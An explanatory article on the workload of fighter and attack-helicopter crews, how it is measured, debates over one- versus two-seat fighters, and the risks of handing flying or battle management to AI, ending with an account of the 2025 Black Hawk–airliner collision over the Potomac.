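# Combat aircrew, cockpit automation and the risks of letting AI manage the air battle

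## What does a combat aircrew do, and which parts could a machine take over?

Combat aircrew fly and fight from military aircraft. They include the pilot of a single-seat fighter, the pilot and weapon systems officer of a two-seat fighter, and the pilot and co-pilot/gunner of an attack helicopter. They have to control the aircraft while following and taking part in a battle among many other aircraft and ground forces. Engineers have been moving parts of this work to machines since the first autopilots appeared shortly before the First World War. *Automation* (2003), from the US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a human used to carry out. By that definition, modern fighters automate many functions. AI has widened the range of functions that machines could take over. Researchers have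 let AI software fly dogfights, and air forces have begun testing other AI software that proposes who should attack which target.

### One strike sortie

When four fighters set out to bomb a defended target a few hundred miles away, the pilots first take off, climb and join up in formation. From then on, the other three must hold their positions relative to the leader, often a mile or more away. The leader checks in by radio with air traffic control and then with the controllers who run the battle. The fighters may have to meet a tanker and fly within metres of it for several minutes while they refuel. They must also reach a given point at a given second, because escorts and jamming aircraft follow the same schedule.

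Over hostile territory, the pilot searches with radar, compares what it shows with reports from other aircraft, and works out which contacts are hostile. The pilot also has to defend the aircraft. A receiver sounds a tone when it picks up enemy radar, and the pilot decides whether to turn, jam or release decoys. Near the target, the pilot finds it in the picture from a targeting pod (a camera and laser under the aircraft), checks it against the briefing, sets up the bomb and flies to the release point. The pilot then flies home with less fuel, perhaps refuelling from another tanker, and may have to land at night and in rain.

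A trained pilot can do any one of these tasks comfortably, but they overlap. In the last minute before release, while the aircraft covers about eight miles, the pilot may be studying the camera picture when the warning tone sounds and a wingman calls out a missile.

*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US Army, lists five primary tasks for a military pilot: fly, navigate, communicate, manage the aircraft's systems, and use the weapons. *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance* (Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen) reprints an inventory of what a pilot needs to know in air combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fire missiles at opponents too distant to see. It has ten entries for each non-friendly aircraft, including position, type, weapons, tactics, declared identity, and whether anyone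 has already targeted it. With four hostile jets, the pilot has forty items to track, many of which keep changing, and the inventory has another ten entries for the pilot's own side.

### Who does which job

How a crew shares the work depends on the aircraft, and air forces and individual crews vary the split. A common pattern looks like this:

| Job | Single-seat fighter | Two-seat fighter | Attack helicopter |
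|---|---|---|---|
| Flying and formation | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Navigation and fuel | Pilot | Both | Both |
| Radio | Pilot | Both, by agreement | Both, by agreement |
| Sensors | Pilot | Mostly the weapon systems officer | Mostly the co-pilot/gunner |
| Weapons | Pilot | Either, depending on the weapon | Mostly the co-pilot/gunner |
| Defence | Pilot | Both | Both |

Single-seat pilots are less isolated than the first column suggests. Harris and colleagues point out that they seldom fly alone and usually operate in fours, or at least in pairs, dividing the search for hostile aircraft among them. But a second person does not double the work a crew can do, because talking and coordinating also take effort.

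Roth and colleagues retell an incident, first described to researchers by an experienced Apache pilot, in which one crew member took on more work to help the other. The pilot was leading two Apaches covering soldiers in a mountain village. The crews had planned an orbit that the helicopter's automatic hold modes could fly, but the soldiers then moved up towards a rock overhang that the sensors could not keep in view from that orbit. The pilot switched to flying a series of turns by hand through a narrow band of airspace, which made his own job harder but let his co-pilot/gunner keep watching the overhang. This is one pilot's recollection of one mission, but it is a useful example because the automatic modes would have made the flying easier at the expense of the crew's view of the overhang.

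An air battle manager, an officer on the ground or in a radar aircraft, directs the fighter crews and assigns them targets. The battle manager has a wider radar picture than any one fighter and does not have to fly an aircraft. The manager tells crews what is ahead of them, warns them of threats they can't see, sends one flight to intercept and another to refuel, and tries to keep two flights from chasing the same target while another gets through. This work, called battlespace management, consists of tracking friendly, hostile and neutral forces in an area and deciding who goes where and who engages what. Fighter crews, especially flight leaders, do some of it themselves, and they do more when the radio link to the battle manager fails.

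### Workload and spare capacity

Workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up, and the rest is spare capacity. Two pilots can fly the same task equally well while one has plenty of spare capacity and the other almost none, so scoring only their flying won't reveal the difference. According to Harris and colleagues, as the task gets harder, the performance of the pilot with less spare capacity declines first, and past a certain point both perform badly however hard they try.

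Researchers need a way to measure a pilot's spare mental capacity. One method is to give the pilot a secondary task, such as answering radio prompts, and time the answers. Another is to record heart rate or brain activity, though stress and tiredness also affect those signals. The most common method is to have the pilot rate the workload.

The Bedford scale is named after the British research airfield where test pilots helped to develop it. Roscoe's *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate* describes its ten points. The pilot chooses a rating by answering up to three yes-or-no questions. If the pilot could not complete the task, the rating is 10. If the task could be completed but the workload was not tolerable, the rating is 7, 8 or 9, running from very little spare capacity to none and serious doubt about keeping up the effort. If the workload was tolerable but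 not satisfactory without reduction, the rating is 4, 5 or 6, and the pilot has some spare capacity but cannot give other tasks the attention they deserve. If the workload was satisfactory, the rating is 1, 2 or 3, and even at 3 the pilot has enough spare capacity for every additional task worth doing.

Whoever uses the scale must first specify the task, and effort put into anything else counts as spare capacity. If the task is flying the aircraft, following the battle has to fit into the capacity that flying leaves, and a pilot who rates the flying at 7 has very little left.

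Roscoe acknowledges that ratings depend on personal experience, so one pilot's 5 is not comparable with another's. The steps on the scale are also unequal, which makes averages suspect. A pilot alone in a jet may be too busy to give a rating in flight, and about one pilot in five gave ratings that agreed poorly with heart rate. Ridgway, Shattock and Hare (2018), in *Beyond Bedford; Development of a Two-Dimensional Pilot Workload Rating Scale*, found no existing scale comprehensive enough for their flight-test work and set out to record both the greatest effort and how long it lasted.

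The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, rates workload on six factors. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based it on 16 experiments, which included simple laboratory tasks and aircraft simulations. According to NASA's manual, a person rates each factor from 0 to 100, then goes through all 15 possible pairs of factors and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it is picked. The overall score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15. If a pilot rates mental demand at 60 and picks it in five pairs, it adds 60 × 5 / 15 = 20 points to the overall score.

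*Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) analyses 711 of the 716 simulator missions that 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots flew against opponents beyond visual range. The pilots set their weights before flying, using a different method from the 15 pairs, but the weighted sum is calculated the same way.

| Rating | What the pilot judges | Average rating | Average points in the weighted score |
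|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 51.8 | 11.5 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, controlling | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 49.5 | 9.5 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goals, from good to poor | 47.0 | 8.3 |
| Effort | How hard the pilot had to work | 41.1 | 7.7 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 54.7 | 8.8 |
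| Overall | | | 47.0 |

The paper's text lists mental demand and effort as the highest ratings, but its table shows frustration as the highest. Physical demand adds little to the score, but most fighter simulators do not move, so pilots feel none of the forces of a hard turn. A score of 47 is also a poor guide to the worst minute of a mission, because pilots fill in the form after landing and, as Harris and colleagues note, it is unclear whether they report the average or the peak.

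### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is around you, what it means and what it will do next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined these three levels, each of which depends on the one before. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested them by having 31 volunteers, most of them not pilots, run a simplified cockpit simulation that stopped without warning. With the screen blank, the volunteers answered questions such as whether a fuel pump was on, whether the level in a tank was rising or falling, and whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds. A person can get the first question right and the third wrong, and in combat the third kind matters most.

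Asking people how aware they were is a poor substitute for testing them. Roth and colleagues cite Endsley's comparison of many studies, which found that people's ratings of their own awareness differed from their test results and matched their confidence more closely than their knowledge. Pilots are close to the best available witnesses to their own workload, because workload is largely a matter of what they experience, but those who say they had the whole picture may be wrong and have no way of knowing it.

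Low workload also does not show that a crew is performing well. Harris and colleagues report that, in simulated air combat, pilots with a poor grasp of the tactical situation had both low workload and low performance. They did not know that they should have been working harder. A machine that makes a crew's job feel easy might have freed their attention for the battle or left them unaware of it, and a workload score alone does not show which.

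### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages of a task, each of which a machine can take over to a greater or lesser degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A long-range missile shot involves all four stages.

Gathering means sweeping with radar and receiving contacts from other aircraft over a data link. Analysis turns those returns into a track with a speed and heading, identifies it as hostile, friendly or unknown, and calculates whether the missile could reach it. Choosing means deciding whether to shoot, at which track, when, and from which aircraft. Acting means launching the missile, which then steers itself, though the fighter's radar may keep sending it updates. A fighter's computers already do nearly all of the gathering, much of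 the analysis and most of the acting. The pilot mainly makes the choice and questions the analysis when something about it looks wrong.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* partly supports the idea that machines should act and people should choose. Thirty people ran a simulated control task with different parts of it automated. Automating the action improved performance most while everything worked, but when the automation failed, people whose actions had been automated were worse at recovering. Automating the choice lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly. Performance was worse when human and machine drew up the options together than when either did so alone. This was a laboratory task without the danger of combat, so the results may not carry over to a cockpit. They do suggest that automation can make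 a crew feel less burdened without making it perform much better.

### Three kinds of software

Most cockpit automation follows fixed rules. An autopilot that holds altitude compares the actual height with the selected one and moves the controls to correct any difference. Engineers wrote the rule, can read it, and can test it in extreme cases. The software still applies the rule in situations they did not foresee.

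Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward, usually over many simulated runs. To train a dogfighting controller, engineers might award points for getting behind the opponent and deduct them for hitting the ground. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished controller takes in data such as speed, height and the opponent's bearing, and issues control commands many times a second. Because it learns from scores instead of following manoeuvres written by engineers, it can find ones they never thought of, but nobody can tell from its code what it will do in conditions unlike the simulation. If the scoring omits something important, such as a safe distance from a friendly aircraft, training won't teach the controller to maintain it.

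A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training makes it follow instructions. It can take in a commander's order and a list of aircraft and write a course of action, which is a plan for which aircraft and weapons do what, where and when. It handles requests that no rule-writer foresaw, but it can also produce a fluent plan that sends a jet further than its fuel will take it. It is generally too slow to fly an aircraft through a fight, which requires new commands every fraction of a second. Developers can combine the three, for instance by having fixed-rule code check the fuel in a plan that a language model wrote.

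### Handing over the flying, or handing over the battle

A crew can hand over the flying to a machine and concentrate on managing the battle. The machine holds formation, follows the terrain or even manoeuvres against an opponent, while the human works out what the other side is doing. The pilot can usually check the machine against something simple and visible, such as altitude or the distance to the next aircraft. When the machine goes wrong, the danger is immediate and may well be fatal, but it is mostly limited to one aircraft and whatever is near it.

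A crew or a command can instead hand over the management of the battle. Software then decides where each aircraft goes and what it engages, or proposes a plan so persuasive that people merely agree to it. A mistake in that software can affect every aircraft that acts on its plan. If it misidentifies a friendly aircraft as hostile, several crews may attack it. The software's plan is also harder to check, because a person has to understand the battle independently to judge whether the plan is sound, and the software was supposed to relieve people of that work.

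Battle management takes place in the cockpit as well as at the command post. An uncrewed jet that flies itself to a point the pilot has picked has taken over flying. If it also picks which of two contacts to attack, it has taken over some battle management, even though it is a single aircraft firing a single missile.

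## How do fighter crews describe the work of flying and fighting by hand?

In a 2025 interview with the Telegraph, retold by the Greek news site Protagon, Greg Bagwell, a retired air marshal of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), compared flying a fighter with driving a Formula 1 car while playing chess. The pilot needs hand-eye coordination at high speed, and must also work out in three dimensions where the other aircraft are and where they are going, with a fraction of a second for each decision and the ground passing at 14 kilometres a minute. According to *Air Marshal Greg Bagwell CB CBE*, a profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the British defence think tank where he is a fellow, Bagwell flew the Tornado and the F-18 on operations for over 20 years. The Tornado has a second seat, so on many of those sorties another crew member shared the tactical work.

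The American pilot Richard Bach, who flew without a second crew member, wrote in 1963, "I do everything myself, from engine start to engine shutdown." His jobs included tuning radios in bad weather, calling controllers, handling emergencies and watching the airspeed before landing. Mansikka (2016) quotes the passage at the start of *Fighter Pilot's Performance and Mental Workload*, a doctoral thesis on Finnish F/A-18 pilots, and then gives a longer list for a modern single-seater: missiles, bombs, the aircraft's own sensors and other people's, several displays, electronic warfare equipment and the rules on when to shoot.

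Heikki Mansikka, a former fighter pilot, considers basic control of a modern fighter simple for an experienced pilot. Computers smooth the controls, the engines respond at once, and the essential figures are displayed in the pilot's line of sight. Engineers have made flying the aircraft easier but the tactical work harder. Bagwell compares the flying to driving and the tactics to chess.

To convey how a pilot's tasks overlap, an F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, asked office workers to imagine listening to a news broadcast, absorbing the details and preparing a reply while busy with something else. Stewart Campbell, a retired RAF Tornado pilot, described constant mental arithmetic about heights, speeds and flight paths. A missile can fly only so far, and if the pilot fires at the wrong moment, the target may outrun it. In the simulator where Campbell was speaking,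 he had four missiles, so he had to avoid wasting any.

The numbers in this arithmetic are uncertain. Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish EF-18 pilot, points out in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a pilot has to infer an opponent's speed, height and heading from sensors that may be wrong.

### The flying that is still hard

In a hard turn a pilot may weigh nine times as much as usual, so a head and helmet weighing 6 kilograms press down like 54. Blood drains from the brain, and the pilot counters this by tensing the legs and stomach and breathing in short, forced gasps. A pilot who does this badly loses vision from the edges inwards and may then lose consciousness. The effort also leaves less attention for the radar and makes talking difficult, even for a pilot who does it well.

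Low flying hides an aircraft from radar but leaves little room for inattention. At Bagwell's speed of 14 kilometres a minute, 75 metres above flat ground, an aircraft descending at one degree hits the ground in about 18 seconds, and at three degrees in about six. The pilot can look down at a display only briefly, and hills and pylons can leave even less time.

When refuelling at night, the pilot has to make small, continuous corrections beside a tanker visible mostly as a few lights. Distance is hard to judge in the dark. The inner ear also stops sensing a steady turn after a while, so when the tanker rolls level the pilot may feel a turn in the opposite direction. The pilot, who may already have been flying for several hours, has to trust the lights and instruments over that feeling until the tanks are full.

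Pilots learn to do these things with little conscious thought. *Volume 06 Aviation Medicine*, a British government text, explains that practice can make a mentally demanding activity easy, and that a surprise can suddenly make it demanding again. Its example is riding a bicycle, which takes hardly any thought until a tyre bursts at speed. This fits Mansikka's view that flying the aircraft is simple, but it also means a pilot's spare mental capacity can vanish within seconds.

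### What an overloaded pilot drops

Instructors teach pilots to fly first, navigate second and communicate third. Aircrew often say that an overloaded pilot drops these tasks in reverse order, and that hearing goes first. Somebody calls over a working radio, and the pilot later has no memory of the call.

The US National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) describes a mechanism that could produce this. Coping with stress uses up some of the resources a person needs for a task, and one way to keep performing is to filter out cues that don't matter for it. Because a sound can be the most relevant cue, the mechanism doesn't predict that people will always stop noticing sounds first.

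In an experiment for his thesis, Mansikka studied 32 combat-ready Finnish F/A-18 pilots, each flying a simulator as the fourth aircraft in a formation of four. They made two attacks on opponents beyond visual range and two landing approaches in cloud. Every other aircraft followed a script, and the radio carried recorded calls from real controllers and pilots, along with noise and jamming. During each attack, a radio call assigned the pilot a target, giving its height and its bearing and range from a reference point. The caller normally did not repeat it. The pilot had to remember the numbers, match them to a moving picture on the displays and turn sensors and weapons on the right aircraft while other calls continued.

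An instructor scored the flying and tactics, and Mansikka used the average gap between heartbeats as a sign of workload. A shorter gap means a faster heart rate, which he assumes reflects a heavier workload.

| Phase | Average score | Average gap between heartbeats (milliseconds) | Carried out the targeting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 57.0% | 650 | 43.8% |
| Attack B | 44.8% | 680 | 12.5% |
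| Approach straight after combat | 69.1% | 644 | |
| Approach after diverting to another airfield | 82.1% | 659 | |
| Sitting still afterwards | | 768 | |

In the second attack, only 4 of the 32 pilots found the right target and went after it. That result fits the claim about hearing, but it also fits other explanations. Mansikka notes of an earlier experiment that when a pilot doesn't respond, the researcher can't tell whether the pilot missed the message, forgot it or chose to do something more urgent.

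He thinks the pilots in attack B did not grasp what the mission required, so they scored badly without working especially hard. The averages fit this explanation, since scores and apparent workload were both lower than in attack A. But within each attack he found no significant correlation between pilots' scores and their heart measures, so the results do not show that the worst pilots were the most relaxed. The two attacks also presented different threats, which could have affected the heart measure in other ways.

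Eighteen pilots in a Swedish simulator flew 72 fast, low-level missions while researchers varied the complexity of the tactical information on a display low in the cockpit. Even moderately complex information interfered with the flying. Pilots flew higher, which gives more clearance from the ground but more exposure to enemy radar. They also held their height less steadily and took longer to correct errors. The effect was greatest 20 to 40 seconds after the amount of information changed, when a pilot might well have thought the busy moment was over.

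Those pilots let their height wander while they read a display, which is the opposite of what instructors teach. The pilots who flew better also tended to handle the information better, so they were not simply trading one task for the other. The two experiments give little support to the idea that pilots drop tasks in a fixed order. The first task dropped probably depends on where the pilot's attention already is, and a radio call is easy to lose because it comes once and leaves nothing to look back at.

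### Good scores with little to spare

Mansikka, Simola and colleagues (2016), in *Fighter pilots’ heart rate, heart rate variation and performance during instrument approaches*, deliberately pushed pilots past the point where they could cope. Thirty-five Finnish F/A-18 pilots repeatedly flew the same landing approach in a simulator, starting at different distances from the runway. Runs lasted from 2 minutes 20 seconds to 6 minutes 35 seconds. While flying, the pilots also had to retune radios, answer controllers, deal with engine warnings and work out a landing speed in kilometres per hour. An examiner stopped the replay every half nautical mile and scored errors in speed, height and direction.

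Heart measures from 28 of the pilots distinguished each pilot's good baseline approach from one just below the 60 per cent pass mark, but did not distinguish that just-failing approach from the pilot's worst. Mansikka and colleagues suspect that some pilots found the hardest runs impossible and gave up, which would have reduced their effort as well as their performance. The heart analysis excludes the three shortest runs, two because they were too brief and one because of gaps in the data, so it does not cover the greatest time pressure.

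For the next study in his thesis, Mansikka recorded heartbeats during official instrument-flying tests in the simulator, with results from 24 pilots. Average scores stayed between 90 and 97 per cent in every part of the test. Of the 15 possible pairs of parts, eight had no significant difference in score, but in six of those eight at least one heart measure differed. The pilots kept up their scores by working harder in some parts than in others, which the examiner's marks could not show. The differences in heart rate were small, though, with averages between about 90 and 94 beats a minute, and they don't show how near any pilot was to the limit.

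Pilots who fly an approach well in a test may fly it much less well straight after combat. In the instrument test, pilots averaged 94 per cent. In the combat experiment, a different group averaged 69 per cent on the same type of approach, and one pilot scored 4 per cent. This group had just left the fight at high speed and was following another aircraft by radar while slowing down to land, so the pilots had several extra tasks that were simple but came all at once.

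Evidence from real flights is harder to collect. Svensson, Angelborg-Thanderz and Wilson's *Models of Pilot Performance for Systems and Mission Evaluation* (1999) uses questionnaires from 20 fighter pilots over 150 flights, then adds heart, eye-movement and blink recordings from 15 pilots on 40 simulated missions. Workload was higher on more complex missions, and awareness and performance were poorer when workload was higher. In the simulator, pilots' hearts beat faster and they blinked less as the task became harder. The results are consistent with complexity raising workload and workload reducing performance, but much of the evidence comes from pilots' own reports.

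Svensson and colleagues also warn that pilots compensate for a harder task, so their performance may not drop until they have almost no capacity left. They note that heart rate rises less in simulators than in the air, so the Finnish results may understate the strain of a real sortie, which adds g-forces and the risk of death.

### One seat or two

Armed forces have argued for at least fifty years over whether to put a second person in a fighter. In the early 1970s the US Navy was testing the two-seat F-14, which carried long-range radar-guided missiles. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Lightweights and Heavyweights* (1973) explains that the F-14's weapon system needed both a pilot and a naval flight officer, who sat in the back, to operate fully. Many people instead wanted a small, agile single-seater with only short-range weapons, and the US Air Force was already building prototypes that led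 to the F-16 and the F/A-18.

Both aircraft then gained long-range missiles, guided bombs and targeting pods, and most still had one seat. One person had seemed enough because the aircraft would be simple, but the Fighter Sweep pilot thinks no operational fighter offers more ways to multitask than the F-16.

By 1986, supporters of single-seat fighters could argue that one person was able to operate a highly automated aircraft with several missions. The U.S. Naval Institute's *One Seat Versus Two* (1986) acknowledges this, but says it still seemed logical to give such complex weapons to two skilled operators. It asks why the navy kept buying the single-seat Hornet.

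Part of the case for single-seat fighters is that a second cockpit adds weight and takes up space that could hold fuel. The air force also has to train a second person and risk that person's life, and the two crew members have to spend time talking to each other. Sensor fusion, software that merges readings from several sensors into one picture, now does some of the back-seater's old work. The Diplomat's *Are Two-Seat Fighters Obsolete* (2020) adds that many two-seat versions existed mainly to let an instructor fly with a pilot new to the type. Simulators have taken over much of that training.

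Supporters of the second seat argue that it helps when the plan changes. A single pilot can attack a fixed target that planners have studied for days, but finding moving vehicles, identifying them and talking to nearby troops are much harder to do alone while flying low. After the 1991 Gulf War, the French air force, which had wanted the two-seat Rafale mainly as a trainer, decided that two-seaters should make up 60 per cent of its Rafale fleet.

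In 2020 The Diplomat knew of no existing or proposed two-seat version of any of the newest stealth fighters. Two years later Ichaso cited pictures of a two-seat Chinese J-20, as well as a Russian design under consideration. He called the reasons for the second seat opaque but thought the next generation of fighters might benefit from a weapon systems officer. The US Air Force bought the F-15EX, which has a rear cockpit, but planned to leave that cockpit unused. The War Zone's *USAF Should Look at China’s Future Multi-Crew Fighter Model for F-15EX* argues that this wastes a seat for someone who could direct uncrewed aircraft.

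The disagreement is over whether a second crew member frees more of the pilot's attention than working together takes up, and the answer probably varies with the mission. A weapon systems officer could take over jobs such as catching a radio order that comes only once and finding the right target from it, which most of the Finnish pilots failed to do alone. But Mansikka tested only single-seat pilots. A fair comparison would run the same attacks with one person and then with two, using the same displays. Until somebody does that, the case for two seats looks strongest for improvised attacks on moving targets and weaker for missions that a crew can plan in advance.

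### How far to trust the accounts

In Outlook India's *Survival Instinct and Training*, an Indian Air Force pilot describes seven failures in 2 minutes 40 seconds on a flight that ended with his ejection. He recalls that his mind stayed clear and worked more efficiently than usual, and that time seemed to stretch. His account may be accurate, but pilots whose minds did clutter are less likely to have survived to write one, so stories like his cannot show how often training works in such emergencies.

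Memory and retelling both change what survivors report. Svensson and colleagues note that people rate their workload higher close to the busiest moment than they do later, and a memoir may be written decades afterwards. RUSI's *Fighter pilots used to be gods* (2025) reproduces one sentence of Bagwell's interview in English, in which he says that few jobs short of being an astronaut are as "selective". Protagon's Greek version uses a word meaning "demanding", which turns a remark about recruitment into one about workload, and a reader of the Greek would have no reason to suspect the change.

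Pilots also have something to gain or lose from how they describe their work. Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris (2018), in *Comparison of NASA-TLX scale, Modified Cooper-Harper scale and mean inter-beat interval*, warn that people may report an acceptable workload when they are overloaded, especially if the answer could affect their selection or assessment. After retirement, pilots may instead have an incentive to overstate the difficulty, since having done a nearly impossible job for 20 years reflects well on them. Ichaso, who spent his career in fast jets, concludes that crewed fighters have a future. Campbell expects AI to win in the end, and Forces News' *Digital dogfight* reports that he had teamed up with a former French pilot to test an AI pilot made by the defence company Helsing. Their forecasts may still be right, but deserve less weight than their descriptions of what they used to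 do in the cockpit.

Pilots' workload ratings were fairly reliable when they had no consequences for the pilots' careers. In the 2018 experiment, 27 Finnish F/A-18 pilots flew approaches under growing time pressure and rated their workload on two scales. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, and both the ratings and the heart measure distinguished most of the conditions.

Pilots can also report things that a heart monitor can't detect. In a filmed test that the publisher Macmillan distributes, a pilot with the call sign Boise flew a low-level bombing run while counting backwards from 100, one number a second. He found the counting easier than he had expected, except for the numbers in the sixties. His usual radio number was in that range, and he was used to saying it at the end of every transmission.

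## What makes combat helicopters hard to fly by hand, and can autonomy help?

A hovering helicopter lacks the airflow over wings and tail that helps to steady a fighter in forward flight. Unless the pilot or a stabilising system corrects it, the helicopter begins to tilt and slide within seconds, so the pilot needs both hands and both feet to keep it in one place.

The pilot's left hand works the collective, a lever beside the seat that changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together. Raising it increases lift. The right hand holds the cyclic, a stick that changes each blade's angle as it goes round, which tilts the rotor's thrust and moves the helicopter in the direction of the tilt. The feet rest on pedals that turn the nose by controlling the tail rotor.

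When a helicopter pilot moves one control, the others need adjusting too. To climb a few feet from a hover, a Black Hawk pilot raises the collective. The blades meet more air resistance, so the engines work harder to keep them turning, and the fuselage twists the opposite way, swinging the nose to the right. The pilot presses the left pedal to stop the swing, but the extra tail rotor thrust also pushes the helicopter to the right. Moving the cyclic left stops this slide but tilts some of the rotor's thrust sideways, leaving slightly less to hold the helicopter up. The collective then needs another small adjustment, and a gust can start the cycle again.

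In his memoir *In the Company of Heroes* (2003), the US Army special operations pilot Michael Durant describes losing this balance over Mogadishu in 1993. A rocket-propelled grenade hit the tail of his Black Hawk, the tail rotor came apart soon afterwards, and the fuselage began to spin. His co-pilot, Ray Frank, reached for the engine controls to cut the power, which removes the twisting force.

The Chinook, a transport helicopter, has two rotors that turn in opposite directions, so their twisting forces cancel out and it needs no tail rotor. Its crew still has to correct for wind and drift in an aircraft about 30 metres long, including the rotors.

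### The Apache's display for one eye

Ed Macy, who flew British Army Apaches in Afghanistan, wrote in his memoir *Apache* (2008) that his hands and feet were usually doing four different things at once. He also had to learn to use each eye separately. An Apache pilot wears a small display in front of the right eye. At night it can show a thermal image from a sensor on the helicopter's nose that turns with the pilot's head, with speed, height and heading drawn on top. The left eye looks past the display at the cockpit or the world outside.

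This arrangement lets a pilot fly on a moonless night and read the instruments without looking down. But the sensor sits about three metres ahead of the pilot's head and a metre below it, so nearby objects are not quite where they appear to be in the picture. Showing the picture to only one eye also removes the depth cues that come from comparing two views. And when the eyes receive different images, the brain may switch between them or suppress one, possibly the one the pilot needs.

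Macy recalled that in training his headaches came on within minutes and took about a year to disappear. He once filmed his face during a sortie and saw his eyes moving independently. Healthy eyes normally move together, so eye-tracking equipment would be needed to confirm what he saw.

Researchers have found widespread discomfort among Apache pilots but little sign of lasting harm. In *Visual Survey of Apache Aviators* (1990), Behar and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory questioned 58 pilots, and more than 80 per cent reported at least one visual complaint during or after flying with the display. Pilots also tended to set its focus badly, so that on average the right eye had to focus as if on something less than half a metre away, sometimes for hours, which the researchers thought likely to cause headaches. In a survey of 216 Apache pilots by the same laboratory in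 2000, about nine in ten had at least one complaint.

Neither survey included a comparison group, and pilots of other helicopters also get headaches from long nights under a heavy helmet. The laboratory and the British Army later began a ten-year study comparing British Apache pilots with pilots who used ordinary two-eyed goggles. At its midpoint, they had found no evidence of damage to vision, except possibly to the ability to tell colours apart.

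The display is also a weapon sight, since the Apache's gun can follow the wearer's head. The crew may have to search for targets, talk to soldiers on the ground and, in some Apaches, control a drone.

### Goggles and dust

At night, Black Hawk and Chinook crews generally wear goggles that brighten the available light. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the type that Army crews use. The wearer sees a one-colour image in a circle 40 degrees wide. With the older green version, a pilot has to be 20 feet away to make out something that a person with normal daytime sight could make out from 40 feet. With the newer white version, a pilot 20 feet away can make out what that person could from 25 feet.

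Night-vision goggles generally make low flying at night safer because they reveal ground, cranes and towers that the naked eye would miss. But pilots have to keep turning their heads to see to the sides, and they have to look down under the goggles to read the instruments. An Army pilot the NTSB filmed in a simulator looked under the goggles 19 times in 2 minutes 55 seconds, or about once every nine seconds.

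In brownout, dust blown up by the rotor hides the ground during the last few metres of a landing, when a small sideways drift matters most. The helicopter can roll over if a wheel catches while it is sliding. Night-vision goggles cannot restore the view, because they brighten the light that the dust reflects. The pilot can keep descending without seeing the ground, or climb away through the dust and risk hitting something unseen.

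Crews therefore try to keep moving forward, ahead of the dust, until just before touchdown. On Royal Air Force Chinooks, crewmen look out of the doors and call how far forward the cloud has reached, so the pilot knows how many seconds of clear view remain. The pilot relies on these calls while also making control corrections. Alex Duncan, who flew Chinooks in Helmand, describes dust landings there in *Sweating the Metal* (2011).

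Some helicopters can now make many of the corrections themselves. A hover hold measures movement over the ground and adjusts the controls to cancel any drift. On newer Chinooks the pilot can use a switch to lower the helicopter in small steps while the system holds its position. Other aids show height and drift as symbols that the pilot can steer by in the dust. A hold keeps the helicopter over a chosen spot but cannot detect a ditch or boulder beneath it. The crew needs to spot such obstacles before the dust rises, or use a sensor that can map the ground through it.

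### The collision at Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk hit an airliner that was about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

The helicopter was on a training flight, with no enemy and no weapons to manage. The pilot was taking her annual test on night-vision goggles. An instructor beside her handled the radio and watched for other aircraft, with help from a crew chief behind them. They were following a published helicopter route down the Potomac River that had a maximum altitude of 200 feet near the airport. The wind was from behind and to the right, gusting to 23 knots. The cockpit recorder captured the instructor coaching the pilot in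 the corrections that any helicopter needs, including "lots of right pedal".

Most aircraft that evening were approaching runway 1, straight in from the south. The controller had asked the airliner to use runway 33 instead to make room for departures. That approach meant turning right and then curving back left across the river.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 min 27 s | The instructor tells the pilot she is at 300 feet and asks her to come down |
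| 1 min 57 s | The controller points out the airliner, 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor answers that he has it in sight |
| 26 s | A conflict alert starts in the control tower |
| 20 s | The controller asks whether the helicopter crew can see the airliner. At about the same time, the airliner's pilots hear an automatic warning of traffic |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but most of the instruction does not get through |
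| 15 s | The instructor says again that he has the aircraft in sight. The two are less than a nautical mile apart |
| 6 s | The instructor asks the pilot to come left |
| 0 | The aircraft collide 278 feet above the river |

**Altitude.** The helicopter was nearly 80 feet above the route's 200-foot ceiling, but its crew probably believed they were below it. The altimeters calculated height from air pressure, and NTSB concluded that they probably read about 100 feet low. This had several causes. The instruments had errors within permitted limits, the rotor disturbed the pressure they measured, and the mountings for external fuel tanks disturbed it further. In the year or so before the crash, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route exceeded the ceiling at some point. Even a helicopter flying exactly at the ceiling would have passed only about 80 feet below this airliner.

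The instructor twice reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant that his crew would watch the airliner and stay clear of it. The controller agreed both times. The NTSB thinks the instructor either picked out the wrong aircraft or answered by habit without identifying any. Five aircraft were approaching from the south, and only 5 to 7 per cent of arrivals from that direction had used runway 33 in the previous year. His last request, to come left, would have taken the helicopter further from traffic for runway 1, which makes sense only if he thought the controller was worried about one of those aircraft.

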